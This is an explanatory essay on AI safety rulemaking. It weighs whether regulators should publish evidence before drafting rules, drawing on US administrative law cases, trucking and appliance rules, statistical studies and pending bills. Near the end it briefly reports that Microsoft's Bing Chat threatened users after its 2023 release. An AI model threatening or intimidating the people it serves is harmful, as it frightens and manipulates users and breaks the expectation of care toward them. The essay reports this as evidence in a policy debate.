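# Should AI safety regulators publish their evidence before drafting rules?

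## How a safety rule is made and where evidence enters

Rulemaking is the process by which a government agency writes binding rules under a law, such as limits on cement dust, truck drivers' hours or radio interference. A regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would use rulemaking or a similar process to tell developers what they must test, report or avoid.

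An AI safety regulator has to decide when to publish its evidence. It can publish what it knows about a risk, invite criticism, and only then draft a rule. It can publish the evidence and the draft together. Or it can start with a modest rule, such as a duty to report test results, mainly to learn about the risk. Most of the measurements relevant to this choice come from United States agencies that work on matters far from AI. They apply only in part to AI, since frontier models change within months and a handful of companies hold most of the data about them.

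### The steps in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic sequence. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the significant comments. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) points out that an agency must go through the same steps to change or repeal a rule. This matters for AI safety, where a first rule will probably need revising.

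Work on a rule begins well before the agency proposes it. Congress may order a rule, an outsider may petition for one, or staff may spot a problem. The FCC (the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks) says in a public guide to its procedure that staff weigh alternatives at this point, including having no rule. Staff also run tests, commission studies and talk to companies. To collect information from ten or more entities, they need approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major rules. Getting that approval can take about 120 days.

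The agency may then ask the public for input before drafting. In an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), it seeks comment on whether to regulate and what a rule might contain. A request for information is a set of questions that doesn't commit the agency to making a rule, and the FCC has its own variant, the notice of inquiry. These steps are optional unless a statute or the agency's own rules require them. According to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*, an agency that has issued an advance notice must still publish a proposed rule before it can issue a final one.

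An agency proposes a rule in a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM), which normally contains the draft text and the agency's reasons. For rules with the largest economic effects, usually $100 million or more a year, the agency adds a regulatory impact analysis, which assesses the problem, the alternatives, and their costs and benefits. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines rules with effects of that size as "economically significant."

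The public then comments on the proposal. The FCC generally allows at least 30 days for comments, and longer for technical subjects, followed by a round of replies in which commenters can criticize each other's submissions. The final rule has to be one that readers of the proposal could have foreseen, which lawyers call the logical outgrowth test. Anyone the rule affects can then challenge it in court, where judges examine the record the agency compiled.

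An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", which courts treat as essentially an emergency exception. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act gives the example of an air-accident investigation that reveals a danger too urgent to wait. In such cases the agency can issue an interim final rule, which binds people at once, and collect comments afterwards. Interim rules tend to last. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count in which agencies never finalised about 60% of those published since the early 1990s. They also cite an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 went without notice and comment. Some of those rules fall under ordinary exemptions, such as those for grants or internal procedure, so the figure does not show how often agencies claimed an emergency. Judges do not always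 accept an agency's decision to skip notice and comment. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, sided with several states against an Energy Department rule on cooking appliances that the department had issued without advance notice.

### What an agency must disclose in any case

An American agency must disclose the basis for a proposed rule, whether or not it publishes its evidence before drafting. The leading case concerned cement dust. In August 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on the particles that new cement plants could emit, and in December it set the limit at 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed to the kiln. EPA released a background document with the proposal but left out where and how its contractor had run the only successful test on a dry-process kiln. Manufacturers got those details in mid-April 1972, four months after the rule was final.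 One of them gave the data to an engineer, who found the sampling faulty and put the emissions at about 0.40 pounds per ton, double the 0.20 that EPA had reported and above the limit.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the matter back to EPA to answer the engineer. The court held that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a proposed rule when it issues the proposal. If a statutory deadline makes that impossible, the agency should release the material as it becomes available, even after issuing the rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, summarises the principle as a duty to open the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule to public comment.

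A court enforced this duty against the FCC over its rules for sending broadband over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. The Commission consulted the public early, through a notice of inquiry in April 2003, but this did not lead it to release its evidence. When amateur operators then asked for its studies of the technology, they got one document. The Commission issued the final rule in October 2004 and only that December released five staff field studies on which it had partly relied, with passages blacked out. In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ordered it to publish the studies in full and take comments on them.

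Fifteen years later, in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle small children. The Commission had estimated the rule's benefits from a database of 209 deaths and near-misses, but for 123 of them it could not tell whether the blind was custom, the kind it wanted to regulate, or off-the-shelf. It withheld the incident reports on privacy grounds, and the court said it could have redacted them instead. The court also faulted the cost-benefit analysis and the compliance date, so the withheld reports were only one reason it struck down the rule.

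An agency may improve its evidence after the comment period, provided that commenters saw the substance of it in time. In *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA*, decided on 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected business groups' challenge to EPA's designation of two persistent industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. EPA had published its full impact analysis only with the final rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*, the court accepted this because the analysis grew out of an earlier economic assessment and addressed points raised in the comments.

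The doctrine has a weaker legal basis than its long use suggests. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the panel in the power-line case, followed the precedent but wrote that nothing in the text of the Act supports it. He also wrote that it is hard to reconcile with *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that barred courts from inventing extra procedures for agencies. *Taking the Path Less Travelled*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, describes the same conflict. If the Supreme Court adopted Kavanaugh's view, disclosure would depend much more on what agencies chose to publish.

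Even while the doctrine stands, it has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it covers only studies on which an agency relies, so an agency can keep a study out of the record by declining to rely on it, as Judge David Tatel observed in the power-line case. Second, an agency need not obtain and publish the raw data behind every outside study it uses. The judges in the window-blind case repeated this point, but faulted the Commission for withholding data it already had. Developers run most of the tests on frontier models, so a regulator that relied on their published summaries could presumably meet its legal duty while nobody outside the companies saw the underlying results.

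American law requires an agency to show its evidence by roughly the day it proposes a rule, but the agency can choose to do so earlier.

### Four ways to order the work

That choice comes down to four orderings, which differ in what outsiders have in their hands before a draft exists.

| Ordering | What the agency publishes before the draft | What outsiders can challenge at that point |
|---|---|---|
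| Evidence with the draft | Nothing | Nothing; findings and rule text arrive on the same day |
| Questions first | Questions, perhaps with the changes it is considering, and few or no findings | Whether the agency is asking about the right things |
| Evidence report first | Findings and uncertainties, with no proposal | The findings |
| Options report first | Findings and several possible policies | The findings and the range of policies |

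A rule meant mainly to produce evidence can follow any of these. For example, an agency might ask questions first and then propose a reporting duty.

An advance notice usually belongs under "questions first", since it often contains many questions and little evidence. Scholars who study early notice in American rulemaking mostly study advance notices, because agencies label them and file them in public dockets. Their research on whether rules that begin this way are slower or better therefore tests the effect of asking questions early. It only indirectly tests what would happen if a regulator published its own findings for criticism.

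### One rule from start to finish

The hours-of-service rule for truck drivers illustrates the difference. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limits truckers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off. Electronic logging devices had made violations harder to hide, and drivers' groups and 30 senators wanted more flexibility. On 23 August 2018 the agency responded with an advance notice, FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2018). It consists largely of background on the existing limits and 25 lettered questions about four provisions and two petitions. The agency asked whether longer shifts for short-haul drivers would change carriers' safety record, whether anyone had data on this, and whether drivers would rest enough without the compulsory half-hour break. It cited no safety study, though it mentioned a planned pilot programme to measure fatigue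 in drivers who split their sleep.

FMCSA received more than 5,000 comments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Early but Not Often* (2019), and held five public listening sessions. It published its proposal on 22 August 2019, a day short of a year after the advance notice. It published the final rule, *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), on 1 June 2020, a little over 21 months after the advance notice, and the rule took effect on 29 September.

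The proposal drew 2,874 submissions, fewer than the 2018 questions had, but this is the stage at which FMCSA reports working through the research. Commenters cited about 200 studies, which the agency listed for systematic review, and it judged the available evidence "extensive, but inconclusive". Its advisory committee, meeting after the proposal, said it needed more information to understand the likely effects and worried that the changes might not measurably improve safety. Some of the 2018 comments may have cited research too. Still, the sequence suggests that people are more likely to cite studies when responding to a specific text than to an open question, which is a fair argument for drafting early.

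What changed was modest:

- Short-haul drivers, whom the agency excuses from detailed logs, may now work a 14-hour shift instead of 12 and range 150 air-miles from base instead of 100. The 2018 questions had covered the longer shift but not the wider radius.
- Bad weather or traffic that nobody could have foreseen now extends the working window by up to two hours.
- The half-hour break falls due after eight hours of driving, where before it fell due after eight hours without a break, driving or not. Other work, such as unloading, can count as the break.
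- Drivers may split their rest into seven hours in the sleeper berth and at least two elsewhere, where the berth period used to be eight, as long as the two add up to ten.

In February 2018, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association petitioned for a break of up to three hours that would stop the 14-hour clock. FMCSA asked about the idea in the advance notice, proposed a version in 2019 and dropped it from the final rule. The rest of the rule largely followed the proposal, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FMCSA Issues Final Hours-of-Service Rule Update*. The agency estimated that carriers would save roughly $273 million to $277 million a year, after subtracting a one-time cost to federal and state governments of about $8.6 million, mostly for training inspectors. Opponents petitioned the agency to reconsider, arguing that it had failed in its duty to put safety first.

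### How often agencies ask early

Few rules start with an advance notice. According to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, executive agencies have issued an average of 13 advance notices a year for significant rules since 1993. The yearly number has ranged from two to 31, but the average has hardly changed from one president to the next. Including requests for information and similar documents raises the overall average only to about 14. Agencies issue 200 to 300 significant rules a year, and the Center concludes that fewer than 5% have an advance notice. Its figures give a range of about 4% to 6.5%, so "around one in twenty" is a safer estimate. The count excludes independent agencies, so it omits the FCC's notices of inquiry.

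Other published figures give quite different shares, mainly because they use different denominators. Federal agencies published 2,441 final rules of every kind in 2025 and 3,248 in 2024, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026). Dividing thirteen notices by 3,000 rules gives a meaningless share, less than half of one percent, because the notices belong to significant rules only and the total includes thousands of routine ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) lists 96 of 2,518 active federal actions, or nearly 4%, at the "prerule" stage. That is a snapshot of work in progress, and the category includes more than advance notices.

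Rarity also makes it harder to learn from these rules. The FCC uses notices of inquiry when it faces many alternatives or lacks information, and other agencies probably choose in much the same way. Rules that begin with early questions are therefore likely to be the harder ones, so a simple comparison of their speed or quality with that of other rules would confuse the effect of the notice with the difficulty of the subject. Frontier AI would be a hard case by any measure. The Center's 2019 article listed three questions that still needed detailed analysis: who answers advance notices, how good their comments are, and whether the step speeds or slows a rule.

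### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European governments use other instruments for the same stage. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, opens many of its initiatives with a call for evidence, a short document that outlines the problem and some possible responses and asks for views and data. This is closest to "questions first", because the Commission is mostly requesting evidence at that point and normally publishes its own findings later, in a full impact assessment alongside the draft law.

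A British green paper is closer to "options report first". In it, a government department sets out a problem and the policies it is considering, and invites comment before it commits itself. A white paper with firmer plans often follows, and then a bill. The department decides how much evidence to include in a green paper, and some contain very little. Green and white papers mostly come before legislation, while the government is still deciding whether to act at all. An existing statute may already have settled that question for a regulator writing rules under it.

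## The case for publishing evidence first

People who want regulators to publish evidence before drafting rules point to what happens inside an agency in the years before a proposal appears. Staff collect data, choose an approach, and defend it to their superiors and then to the White House before asking the public for comment. By then, officials don't welcome new facts, economists are defending a choice officials have already made, and it is too late for outsiders to suggest a better option.

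### Before officials commit themselves

Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and Sally Katzen, who ran it under Bill Clinton, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in May 2019. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *From Beginning to End* (2019), they agree on most of it. Dudley said that an agency writes a proposed rule to survive a lawsuit, so it has reason to "circle the wagons" and to narrow both the options and the evidence it considers. Katzen said that staff put so much work into a proposal, and have to justify it so often, that they end up "virtually locked into" it.

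The logical outgrowth test also makes it harder for agencies to act on comments. As Katzen pointed out, an agency that changes its mind dramatically after the comments may have to start again. Dudley wanted early notices kept out of court for a similar reason, arguing that staff would stop asking open questions if an opponent could later quote those questions against them.

That fear has some basis. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warnings for cigarette packets. During White House review, it added an analysis conceding that its estimates of the warnings' effect were generally indistinguishable from zero. *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig and Fike, 2016) recounts that the D.C. Circuit quoted this passage when it overturned the rule. Lawyers at other agencies could conclude that candour is dangerous.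 A defender of early evidence would reply that the FDA would have done better to choose its policy after learning how weak the evidence was.

Katzen gave a warning that weakens part of this case. She said that the more an agency has to put into an early notice, the more invested it becomes in a particular outcome, so she wanted such notices to come early and require little data and analysis. Other reformers want the notice to include a preliminary impact analysis for the public to criticise. A regulator that publishes a full evidence report is taking their side, and would have to hope that findings without a proposed remedy commit it to an outcome less than a draft rule does. That is plausible, but neither witness offered evidence on it.

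### Analysis that follows the decision

Critics have long complained about agencies' economic analysis. Ellig and Fike cite scholars who describe some impact analyses as litigation support, and interviews in which agency economists said analysts often have to justify decisions others have already made. Publishing a preliminary analysis before drafting a rule would make economists start work sooner. It would also let the public check the numbers, which is otherwise mostly OIRA's job.

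The best example is how the Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators. Its policy is to issue an advance notice and take comments for 75 days. The notice lists candidate standards, with estimates of the energy each would save and its cost to consumers, but doesn't propose any of them. This is an options report, as defined above, and it contains far more evidence than the truckers' questions did.

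For a 2010 proposal on household refrigerators and freezers, the notice drew corrections that changed the analysis:

- The department had left out repair costs because it had no data on them. Manufacturers pointed out that efficient models have more parts that fail, and dearer ones. The department then estimated repair rates from an earlier rulemaking on commercial equipment and from *Consumer Reports* magazine, and repair costs partly from the retailer Best Buy.
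- Commenters questioned its use of household surveys to infer how much electricity appliances consume. It obtained metered readings from individual appliances.
- It revised its assumptions about how much of a refrigerator's surface a manufacturer could build from vacuum insulation panels without weakening the cabinet.

Despite criticism, the department kept one assumption, which was its guess at how much retailers add to the price of efficient models. It admitted that it had no data but reasoned that competition would hold the margins down, and it asked about the markup again when it published the proposal.

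This is what the advocates have in mind, and it worked for refrigerators, which suit it because they change slowly and a government laboratory can measure their electricity use. The companies facing the rule also had the best information. Their point about repairs served their interests by making efficient models look more expensive, and it appears to have been right. Still, companies will correct errors that hurt them more readily than errors that help them, and an AI regulator that published its findings would hear first from the developers it meant to regulate.

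When the Department of Labor revised its rules on family and medical leave, it instead began with a request for information in December 2006. It received more than 15,000 comments, published a report on them in June 2007 and proposed a rule in February 2008. The comments revealed confusion over whether work before a long break counted towards the 12 months an employee needs to qualify for leave. The department proposed to ignore any job that ended before a break of five years or more. It also based its estimates of how many people were eligible for leave, and how many took it, on the comments. Asking for comments before writing an evidence report would suit a regulator with little data of its own.

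Ellig and Fike chose these cases to show that early notice can improve an analysis. The cases cannot show how often it does.

### When agencies choose among alternatives

Outsiders need to suggest a different policy before the agency has settled on one. The evidence on when agencies settle comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Developing Regulatory Alternatives Through Early Input* (2021), a report by Christopher Carrigan of George Washington University and Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers. They examined 25 economically significant rules that agencies completed under Presidents Obama and Trump, and interviewed current and former officials from several agencies in five departments.

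The officials said that agencies almost always weigh alternatives, especially for complex or novel rules, and do so long before proposing a rule. As a result, comments on a proposed rule rarely contain an approach the agency has not already considered. Most alternatives, and most of the information about them, come from outside the agency, through channels ranging from advance notices to monthly meetings with interested groups.

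The public documents gave a different impression. In *Increasing Early, Transparent Consideration of Regulatory Alternatives*, an essay on the same research in The Regulatory Review, Carrigan and Shapiro describe proposals that say little about other options. Agencies tended to discuss alternatives in the impact analysis instead, and often picked implausible ones, such as no regulation or an extremely strict standard, which can make the agency's own choice look like the only sensible one.

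Advocates of early evidence can use this research, but it changes their argument. If officials are right, agencies already take outside advice when it matters, privately and from people they know. Publishing evidence would then greatly help an academic who doesn't know a rule is being prepared, but add little for a trade association that already has a regular call with the agency. However, the finding rests on officials' accounts of their own conduct, which written records mostly don't confirm. Some officials may remember a more open process than the one they ran.

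ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-3, based partly on this research, in June 2021. The draft approved by its Committee on Regulation encourages agencies to ask early about alternatives even when no law requires it. Agencies can learn from the answers about costs and benefits, who would bear or receive them, and whether an option is technically feasible. The draft also covers how to reach groups that might not otherwise take part and how to document what they say. Agencies are meant to consider a set of factors and decide for each rule whether early input is worth having, so the draft creates no general duty to ask.

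Carrigan and Shapiro were explicit that publishing evidence first is sometimes not worthwhile. They advised against any broad mandate, and their interviewees acknowledged that a thorough look at alternatives makes it harder to issue a rule on time. Katzen said an advance notice is likely to waste time when a statute leaves the agency nothing to decide, or when there is real agreement about the remedy. Her example of the first was positive train control, a railway safety system for which Congress had specified what the agency must do. Dudley added a third case, routine rules such as the hunting limits that the Interior Department issues several times a year.

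Frontier AI passes these tests fairly easily. The technology is new, experts disagree about the dangers and the remedies, and a first AI safety statute would probably leave a regulator considerable discretion. The difficulty is the time a notice takes. Dudley argued that 90 days adds little when, by one estimate she cited, agencies spend more than five years on a subject before proposing a rule. She also expected early comments to save work later. Her argument is persuasive for refrigerator rules, but 90 days would matter more to a regulator that hopes to draft an AI rule within a year.

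### What the scores show

Ellig and Fike also tested the case statistically. They studied all 71 economically significant proposed rules that cleared White House review from 2008 to 2010 and told people to do or not do something, which excluded rules for spending programmes and taxes. Evaluators at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, had scored the analysis behind each rule on eight criteria, including how easily a reader could check the data, how well the agency explained the problem, and how it treated alternatives, costs and benefits. Each criterion was worth up to five points, for a maximum of 40. The average score was 24.15, and scores ranged from 11 to 33.

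The researchers then read the documents to see what each agency had done before its proposal. They compared scores, controlling for the department, the administration, the size of the rule's effects and several other factors. The table gives their estimates from ordinary least squares, the standard method for such comparisons.

| What the agency did | Rules, out of 71 | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
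| Published any prior notice | 34 | 4.2 points higher |
| Consulted state, local or tribal governments | 12 | 3.8 points higher |
| Used an advisory committee | 32 | 1.6 points higher, weakly significant |
| Held a public meeting before the proposal | 23 | 4.2 points lower |
| Promised a public meeting after the proposal | 21 | No significant difference |

A gain of 4.2 points is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average rule well into the upper part of the range. The results for prior notice, consultation and public meetings kept the same direction and stayed statistically significant under all four methods the researchers tried. Rules that OIRA reviewed for longer also scored better.

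The finding on public meetings is surprising, since meetings look like another form of early openness. Ellig and Fike suggest that when an agency brings interested parties together, it may end up following whatever they agree on, so its analysts put in less effort. Alternatively, the agency may write less down because the people who care have already heard it. The data can't separate these explanations. Either would matter for AI, where a handful of companies could dominate any meeting, and both favour publishing findings for written criticism over holding meetings.

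The result for prior notice is the best measurement available on the subject, but it supports publishing evidence first less directly than it seems to. "Any prior notice" covers four things: an advance notice, a request for information, a notice that new data are available, and an earlier proposed rule. An earlier proposed rule is already a draft. If an agency proposed a rule, withdrew it and proposed it again, the rule counts as having had prior notice, even though the public saw a full text from the beginning. Only the notice of available data strictly counts as publishing evidence, and the study gives no separate estimate for it.

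The researchers repeated the analysis without counting advance notices as prior notice and got very similar results. The finding therefore doesn't depend on advance notices, and it isn't an estimate of what they achieve. Supporters of compulsory notices tend to use it as one, as Dudley did in her written testimony.

Also, no one assigned notices to rules at random. An agency with a good team and a well-understood subject may be more willing to publish early, and would have produced a good analysis regardless. Comparing rules within the same department removes part of this problem, but the result could still come from some offices in a department being more careful than others. Seven of the 13 agencies in the sample issued fewer than four of the rules each, so much of the comparison depends on a few large agencies.

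Ellig and Fike tried to deal with the problem by predicting each agency's use of early notice from outside circumstances, such as a court deadline, and using the prediction in place of the actual choice. The estimate for prior notice fell only slightly, to 3.7 points. This works if a court deadline affects the analysis only by discouraging early notice, but a deadline also leaves economists less time, so the correction may be incomplete. They report finding little connection between these circumstances and the scores after allowing for other factors.

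Ellig and Fike found that prior notice made no significant difference to how well agencies analysed their alternatives. Consultation with state governments was the only early step that did. Early notice seems to have gone with better analysis overall, but not with a detectable improvement in the options considered, the benefit that Carrigan and Shapiro's officials valued most.

Finally, the scores measure the quality of the analysis, and a well-documented analysis can accompany a bad rule. The researchers say they did not estimate whether better analysis leads to rules with greater net benefits, or whether any gain outweighs the delay. Applying the findings to AI requires a further assumption, because all 71 rules date from 2010 or earlier and an economic scorecard is a poor guide to whether anyone has understood a new technical risk.

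### Bills that would make early notice compulsory

In January 2025, U.S. Senators James Lankford and Shelley Moore Capito introduced the *Early Participation in Regulations Act of 2025*, which would require agencies to publish an advance notice at least 90 days before proposing a major rule. Major rules include economically significant ones and any others with large effects on innovation, health or safety, so a substantial AI safety rule would probably qualify. The notice would have to describe the problem, the alternatives under consideration and the agency's legal authority, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

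The bill exempts routine rules, rules with statutory or court deadlines, and cases where OIRA's administrator finds that a notice would not serve the public interest. Courts could not review those findings or strike down a rule because the proposal differed from the earlier notice. At the 2019 hearing, which Lankford chaired, Dudley and Katzen both supported an earlier version of the bill. Dudley estimated that as many as 70 rules a year might need a notice, before exceptions, compared with the roughly 13 notices a year that executive agencies issue now.

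A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Regulatory Accountability Act* (2025), contains a similar duty and would also require agencies to publish a timetable and invite the public to suggest alternatives. It goes further than current case law by requiring the agency to release, by the day of the proposal, every study and model it had "developed or relied upon". That would close the gap Judge Tatel identified in the power-line case. However, the bill keeps the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, and AI developers would describe much of their test data as trade secrets.

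Neither bill requires an agency to publish findings before it drafts a rule. Under both, the advance notice must include "any data or categories of data" that the agency has identified as relevant or plans to consult. An agency could comply by naming the kinds of data it plans to use and asking questions. It would not have to publish the evidence itself until it proposed the rule.

Neither bill looks close to passing. The first bill's record on govinfo (2025), the federal government's publishing site, ends with its referral to committee on the day Lankford introduced it. The second bill and its House companion were still in committee in September 2026, according to *US SB1708* (2025) and *US HB3525* (2025) on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation. All three lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. A 2017 version had sponsors from both parties, but its supporters believe it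 failed largely because it required trial-like hearings on disputed facts. Lankford dropped that requirement, yet the revised bill has no Democratic co-sponsors, as a supporter complains in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the White House to encourage more advance notices through its guidance on economic analysis, which would not require a statute.

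### The case applied to AI

In July 2025 a group of 20 academics and policy researchers, most of them at American universities, argued for this approach in AI policy. They began with what should count as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard. The group's model was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those experts look for original, influential work whose authors are open about its methods, its limits and opposing views, and they do not insist on peer review.

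The group wanted evidence to be useful as well as credible, so it asked regulators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. A test showing that a model can explain how to culture a bacterium is weak evidence of marginal risk if a textbook explains it equally well. This focus gives an evidence report a clear subject, but marginal risk can be hard to measure because someone also has to test what people can do without the model.

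These researchers worry about delay more than Dudley and Katzen did. Tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies to hold off regulation for years, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their own reports forecast severe harm. A demand for more evidence can serve the companies that hold it. So the group wants governments to act now, mostly in ways that bring evidence out:

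- encourage developers to test models before release and to work with outside testers, who should disclose whether the developer pays them and whether they may publish unfavourable results;
- require the largest companies to reveal more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments;
- track the harm that models do after release, with clear standards for who must report an incident and to whom;
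- protect researchers who probe models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service expose them to bans or lawsuits;
- strengthen defences outside AI where the need is already clear, for instance among suppliers of biological materials.

They also favour deciding in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response.

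Compulsory disclosure and incident reporting are themselves rules, and someone has to draft them before they can produce evidence. The group therefore wants evidence published before regulators limit what developers may build or release, but wants disclosure rules written before the evidence exists. The Energy Department could buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use. An AI regulator can test a released model, but it depends on the developer to learn what happened in training, what internal tests found or how people use the product, so it needs the power to obtain that information before it can publish it.

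Even to draft a disclosure rule, regulators must decide which companies it covers. The obvious measures are the computing power or money spent on training, but the researchers warn against relying on either alone. They also call for a set process for updating whatever test a government picks, which implies that the first version will probably be wrong.

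## The case for moving first with a draft or a disclosure rule

A regulator that has to choose a threshold on poor evidence can ask the public what it should be, or it can propose one and invite objections. Several administrative lawyers defend proposing one. They think a proposal starts the debate well enough and that a compulsory stage before it mostly adds delay. Some AI researchers argue separately that the first rule should require developers to produce the evidence regulators lack. The lawyers' argument applies to rules of any kind, while the researchers want quick action only on testing, reporting and disclosure, and accept that a government might wait before it restricts what developers build.

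### Drafting early

In October 2011 a House committee heard testimony on an earlier version of the Regulatory Accountability Act, which would have required advance notices for major rules. Shapiro (2011), in *Testimony of Sidney A. Shapiro*, told the committee that a proposal is "meant to start the discussion, not end it". (Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest University, is not the Stuart Shapiro who studied early input for ACUS.) He said that if comments show an agency has exceeded its powers or misread the science, it must revise or drop the rule, and that courts enforce this duty.

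The ABA Section of Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice's *Comments on H.R. 3010, the Regulatory Accountability Act of 2011* (2011) took the point further. When comments expose a real error, the agency has to hold another round of comment, which turns its first proposal into a "de facto ANPRM". An agency therefore holds a second round only when its draft was wrong, while a compulsory advance notice would require extra work from every agency up front for a benefit that "may be nil". This safeguard depends on the agency admitting its mistake. Katzen and Dudley described officials who resist doing so, partly because of the prospect of a second round.

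A draft also gives people something definite to criticise. A developer can't work out the cost of reporting serious incidents until it knows which incidents count as serious, and a researcher can't tell which ones the reporting duty would miss. Commenters on the truckers' rule, for example, supplied studies in response to the proposal. An early draft can leave options open. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency describe the issues instead of publishing proposed text, and the bar association's lawyers note that agencies sometimes invite comment on a few alternative proposals. An AI regulator could publish two or three definitions of a covered model and ask which companies each would apply to.

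Critics' main complaint about a compulsory extra stage is delay. Dudley estimated the delay at 90 days. Sidney Shapiro allowed three months for the notice and another six to 12 for the agency to answer the comments, on top of the four to eight years he thought a significant rule already takes, including court challenges. Shapiro's estimates are those of an opponent, but he is right that reading the comments takes time.

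Kathryn Kovacs of Rutgers Law School argued in *A Wolf in Sheep's Skin*, published in The Regulatory Review, that an earlier version of Lankford's bill would make it nearly impossible to finish a significant rule within one presidential term. She also expected it to cause lawsuits and push agencies towards guidance documents, which they can issue with little or no public involvement. The shift to guidance would be a serious risk for AI, where a regulator could easily publish voluntary testing advice without ever taking public comment on it.

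An extra comment period also gives opponents another chance to obstruct a rule. Katzen told the 2019 U.S. Senate hearing that agencies doing background research sometimes get a lot of outside help and sometimes "a lot of obstruction". But the critics base this argument on their general experience of rulemaking, not on a study of advance notices.

Kovacs also objected that the old bill would have made agencies include in the notice the data and other evidence they expected to rely on. She thought this would favour companies that can hire "an army of young lawyers" to sift the material. The current U.S. Senate bill would let an agency list just the categories of data it expects to rely on. That partly meets her objection, but it drops the part of the old bill that came closest to an evidence report.

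A compulsory notice can also become a formality. The bill requires only that the notice come at least 90 days before the proposal, so an agency could finish its draft before publishing its questions. Lankford himself raised this concern at the hearing. Katzen said a notice issued after the agency had written its proposal would be useless. She suggested issuing it when a planned rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation, but she didn't want the statute to fix the timing.

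These lawyers oppose making early notice compulsory, but most of them like it when an agency chooses it. Kovacs counted 163 advance notices in one year, far more than the Regulatory Studies Center's average of 13, presumably because the Center counts only significant rules from executive agencies. Since 1981, the ABA Section of Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice has had a policy of encouraging agencies to consult before proposing a rule, at their discretion. It considers advance notices especially useful for "initial forays into a regulated area". A first AI safety rule would be such a foray, so the lawyers' case against compulsion is weakest for that rule and stronger for later revisions, when the regulator knows the subject. They also want agencies to publish their studies no later than the draft, and asked Congress to write the duty from the cement case into law.

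The wider fight over these bills offers little evidence about advance notices, because it centred on the 2017 bill's trial-like hearings. The law professor Richard Pierce, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, called those hearings the "one glaring flaw" in a good effort. Business groups have welcomed compulsory notice. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Bill Would Require Federal Agencies to Give More Notice of Regulations* reports favourably on a committee vote for the Early Participation in Regulations Act. That support is consistent with the suspicion that industry expects to gain from delay, but equally consistent with companies wanting more warning.

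### Making the first rule produce the evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models write and follow safety plans. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. They gave several reasons to distrust the existing research.

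Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model to avoid openly insulting a group of people, yet it will still link that group with subtler stereotypes. A 2024 study by Ren and colleagues found that many standard tests of harmlessness mostly tracked how capable a model was. Rare disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

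Who does the research also matters. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and may miss problems such as caste bias in India. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found an overwhelming emphasis on performance. In *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the same argument, Hiscott (2025) adds that just 2% of those papers mentioned any possible harm. She also cites a 2020 study of a few leading universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

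Microsoft's silence is the most relevant of these examples for a regulator, because nobody outside the company could have supplied the missing information. The other examples suggest that the evidence is incomplete but don't show how misleading it is. Companies also publish some findings that reflect poorly on their products, though they can stop if disclosure is voluntary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew much of its evidence of growing danger from developers' own documents, including an OpenAI statement in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

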